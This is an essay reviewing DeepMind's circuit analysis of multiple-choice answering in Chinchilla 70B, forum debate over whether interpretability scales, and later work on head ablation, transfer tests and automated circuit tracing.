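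Despite the resemblance, the two kinds of head choose differently. In Chinchilla, the keys alone don't identify the correct option, so the query has to specify it. In the decision heads, a single direction in the keys largely determines which option gets the attention. The query affects how sharply the head focuses but hardly changes the ranking. The keys therefore already encode which option to choose, and persuasive text works by changing what they encode.

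*Listening to the Wise Few* also finds heads that select an option at the line break that ends it, in the middle layers of 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The paper reports that the best of these heads work regardless of which symbols are used as labels, so Chinchilla's size alone probably doesn't explain why its heads read the labels. In some of the 24 models, an option could also be read at its label, but not consistently.

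If a model can answer from the end of an option, the option's letter may already be stored there. Wong and colleagues found evidence of this by swapping the labels of two options, then copying in the residual stream from the line breaks after the same answer texts in the original prompt. On a scale where 1 means the original letter's logit is fully restored, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.02 and Qwen3-8B 0.76. These models seem to carry each label forward to its answer text and read it there, which the attention patterns seemed to rule out in Chinchilla.

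The studies used different prompts, training and methods, so it is hard to say why the routes differ. Chinchilla is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot run the newer tests on it.

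## What the study shows about scaling, and how the Alignment Forum read it

The question of whether circuit analysis scales can be split into three, and the Chinchilla study gives a different answer to each. The first is whether the methods run on a large model and find the components that matter. The second is whether the resulting explanation is as good as one for a small model. The third is whether the work is practical for researchers.

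The methods for finding components mostly scaled. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that logit attribution, attention patterns and activation patching all carry over to a 70-billion-parameter model. Logit attribution scales easily because a single run produces scores for every node. Patching all 5,200 nodes one at a time over 128 prompts would have taken about 666,000 runs. The team patched only the 45 nodes they had picked out using attribution.

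The 45 nodes are also few enough for people to study. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in GPT-2 small, so the count less than doubled in a model with 33 times as many nodes. The comparison is rough because the tasks and thresholds differ. It also understates the growth, since the 26 heads include early steps of the circuit and the 45 nodes are only the last ones. Lieberum and colleagues describe the rest of the circuit, apart from some nodes that feed the correct letter heads, as "still undiscovered". They showed that the tools can find the end of a circuit in a large model, but not that they can find a whole circuit.

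The quality of the explanation is harder to judge. The authors call their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory", and their account of the correct letter heads applied only partly to random letters. They also think the final nodes form groups that work more or less independently, some using a general method and some not. If so, a good benchmark score could come from a mixture of general and non-general methods.

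These results don't show that large models are harder to explain than small ones. The team may have found some of the messiness because it asked a harder question than earlier circuit studies had. But the features were messy even though the team had expected such narrow prompts to give clean ones, with little superposition (when a network packs more features into its vectors than they have dimensions).

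Circuit analysis done by hand takes too much labour to scale. The study covered only the last steps of one skill, on six subjects, yet the paper calls the manual identification and classification of components "very labor intensive". It recommends automation, provided that the automated results stay faithful and complete. The project also needed help from colleagues who ran DeepMind's language models and accepted changes to them, which an outside group could not have counted on.

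### Nanda's case for small models

In the Forum post, Nanda wrote more bluntly that nothing fundamental broke at scale, but that the project involved "massive infra pain" and "a many month manual slog" to find the circuit. He guessed that circuits are messy at every scale, in which case researchers can study the mess in small models, where experiments give much faster feedback. The project left him "mildly more optimistic" about focusing on small models.

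The success at 70 billion parameters can be read as an argument for working on small models, because if the same tools work at both sizes and run into the same difficulties, researchers lose little by using the cheaper model. But the study doesn't show that the difficulties are the same. It covered one task in one model, and the smaller Chinchilla models could not do the task, so there was no smaller circuit to compare. The results would look the same if messiness grew with size, shrank with size, or depended mainly on the training data.

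A matched comparison might have been possible. The authors suspect that the small models fail only because they saw few multiple-choice questions in training. If so, training the 7-billion-parameter model on more of them could teach it the skill, and the team could then repeat the analysis on it. The control would be imperfect because thousands of extra questions labelled A to D might themselves encourage features tied to those letters.

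Later work on small models that can match answers to letters gives the guess some support, because several of them also partly mix up an option's position with its usual letter. But those models differ from Chinchilla in much more than size, and some use a different mechanism to find the letter. Nanda's practical advice is safer than the guess behind it, because small models are worth studying if they share some of the large models' problems, even if to a different degree.

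### What the commenters discussed

The post received only three comments, all about why the mechanism was messy. None questioned Nanda's inference about small models.

One commenter asked whether the mechanism would become cleaner if the model were trained until its loss stopped falling, and whether the way DeepMind trained Chinchilla mattered. DeepMind had balanced the model's size against its amount of training data to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of computation. A model trained this way would still improve with more data, so its circuits might have been unfinished.

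The first commenter guessed that the mess is inherent. A model can use "nth item in the list", "labelled A" and "has two incorrect answers before it" together. These features agree on ordinary prompts, so each can add to the score of the right answer, and there is little benefit in relying on only one.

A member of the project also replied, tracing the hope for cleaner circuits partly to work on grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later switches to a general rule. They argued that longer training might not be enough here without randomised labels, because if the second option is always called B, training doesn't push a model to distinguish "look for B" from "look for the second choice". They added that even with unlimited data, a model has limited capacity, so it would probably still spread its representation over many components.

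The argument about labels seems the most useful point in the thread. It would explain the partial success with random letters without reference to model size. Researchers could test it by training two small models, one on lists with fixed labels and one on lists with shuffled labels, and comparing their heads. Small models suit this kind of question, which is a better argument for Nanda's position than the Chinchilla result alone.

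The study also came up in a discussion of MMLU's "moral scenarios" questions, which describe two actions and ask which are clearly wrong, with options such as "Wrong, Not wrong". A commenter suggested that smaller models might do badly on them because they struggle to map what they know onto the multiple-choice format, much as the small Chinchilla models do. Corey Morris, after a quick look at the paper, replied that the team had used subjects on which the model did well. Morris thought the moral scenarios seemed harder because the options have no meaning of their own, so a model may need a second mapping step to choose one.

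### How much of a behaviour an explanation should cover

Critics and defenders of mechanistic interpretability were having a larger argument in 2023 about whether it would ever help with safety. The critics doubted that explaining small circuits would lead to a way to detect deception, and the defenders replied that the uses of basic research are hard to predict.

ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, debated the question that December on LessWrong, a discussion site that shares posts with the Alignment Forum. One opening position in the dialogue is sceptical because current work explains too little of how well models perform. A reply agrees that the field's results are not yet useful outside interpretability, but holds that explaining an important part of a mechanism, or its gist, may be enough.

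These passages do not mention Chinchilla, but the disagreement affects how to judge the study's explanation. Rohin Shah, one of the study's seven authors, wrote in the comments on the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues that circuit finding "continues to work with large models" when the aim is to explain one behaviour. In Shah's view, the main difficulty is that a reasonably small set of components does not recover 99% of the loss, even for that one behaviour. The low-rank account of the correct letter heads falls far below this standard on random letters, though it could still satisfy someone who wants only the gist.

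Another commenter, johnswentworth, proposed a goal short of a full explanation. Researchers could look for a small set of variables that almost completely determines some later part of the computation, which would let them rule out every other influence on it. The 45 nodes, as a cross-section of the circuit, are a rough example. But a cross-section is easiest to find at the very end of the model, where the nodes write the answer directly. One placed before the correct letter heads would rule out more.

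### Model size and attention design

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that how spread out a model's circuits are depends more on the design of its attention heads than on its number of parameters, although circuits are usually expected to spread out as models grow. The paper notes that earlier work on scaling, including the Chinchilla study, did not control for this design. Chinchilla uses standard attention, in which every head has its own keys and values. Most leading models now use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory.

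Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which have standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which have the grouped kind. The tasks were the name-completion task from GPT-2, continuing a repeated sequence, and recalling facts. For each task Venkatesh removed heads, most damaging first, until performance had fallen by 80%:

| Model | Attention | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
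| Pythia 160M | Standard | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Grouped | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between the families is large, and neither shows a steady trend with size across all three tasks. This is some evidence against the idea that more parameters always mean a more diffuse circuit. But the largest model has a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters, and the families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges that separating these causes would require matched models trained with and without grouped attention.

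The counts in the facts column depend heavily on the choice of questions. The column uses questions that every model in a family could answer. When Venkatesh instead used all the questions that Pythia 6.9B could answer, that model's count fell from 93 to 4. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive head for both names and facts is in the first layer. All later layers depend on that one, so removing a head there may damage the model's processing of any text. Venkatesh's control removals were in other layers, so they don't rule this out.

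Even if the pattern holds, it concerns only how easily researchers can locate a circuit. When a behaviour depends on one head, that head could still be hard to explain, as L40 H62 was in Chinchilla.

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested explanations more directly in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Researchers often assign a head a role because removing it damages a behaviour, its output contains relevant information, and restoring the output repairs the damage. Quirke added a test based on the reasoning that if a head selects an operation such as addition, moving its output into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

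One head in Qwen did well on the usual tests for questions about clock times. Restoring its output over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage caused by removing it. Quirke then moved its output from an addition question into a subtraction question, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. But using an output from another subtraction question raised it by 1.34, so the head carried general information about the prompt rather than the instruction to add. None of the heads Quirke tested transferred an operation cleanly, although the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

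Chinchilla's correct letter heads do better on one version of this test. When the DeepMind team moved the heads' queries and keys from one question to another, the answer tended to change accordingly. But both questions used the same four labels, so this does not show whether the heads represented a place in the list or a letter. Quirke also cites earlier findings that simplified versions of a model, including ones built with singular value decomposition, can match it on familiar inputs and diverge on others. The three-dimensional heads similarly diverged on random letters.

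### Automating the work

The labour problem has changed most since 2023. Venkatesh describes one early answer, a 2023 method called ACDC, which repeatedly patches a model to find the smallest set of connections that still produces a behaviour. This saves human effort but takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has about 11,000 pairs of nodes in which one can feed the other, and Chinchilla has more than 13 million. Each run of Chinchilla also takes roughly 600 times as much computation, so testing every pair once would take about 700,000 times as much as in GPT-2 small.

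Other methods avoid most of these runs by using gradients to estimate each patch's effect. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, these methods and those that learn which connections to keep were among the best at locating circuits. The models in that benchmark are again much smaller than Chinchilla.

Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in 2025, also changes the units of the circuit. It trains a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of many features of which only a few are active at a time, and traces how the active features influence one another on a particular prompt. This addresses one weakness of the Chinchilla study, which treated each MLP as a single node, but it greatly increases the number of parts. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used 589,824 features for GPT-2 small, which has 12 MLPs. The original method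 also takes the attention patterns as given, so it could not explain how a correct letter head finds its label.

Automatically found features may reflect patterns in the data rather than concepts the model uses. Lucius Bushnaq had raised this problem about sparse autoencoders, a related way of splitting activations into features, in the comments on the dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues. Bushnaq imagined a model that draws animals using fifty variables such as size and furriness. An autoencoder might find a "giraffe" feature in it because giraffes are common in the data, even though the drawing part of the model never uses that concept. Sam Marks replied that autoencoders trained on a small model with randomised weights found mostly meaningless features, which suggests that the meaningful ones do not come from the data alone. But this doesn't show that a model computes with the features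 people name, and the same doubt applies to the "item number" in Chinchilla's heads.

Nanda's expectations have also changed. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said he thought it unlikely that researchers would ever fully reverse-engineer a large model. He still argued that people are probably safer if they understand a potentially dangerous thing. He also saw value in reading the reasoning that models write out in English, but warned that developers could easily lose this source of information. If partial understanding is the goal, an incomplete account of a circuit can be worth having, but researchers have to justify spending months on it when there are easier ways to learn what a model is doing.
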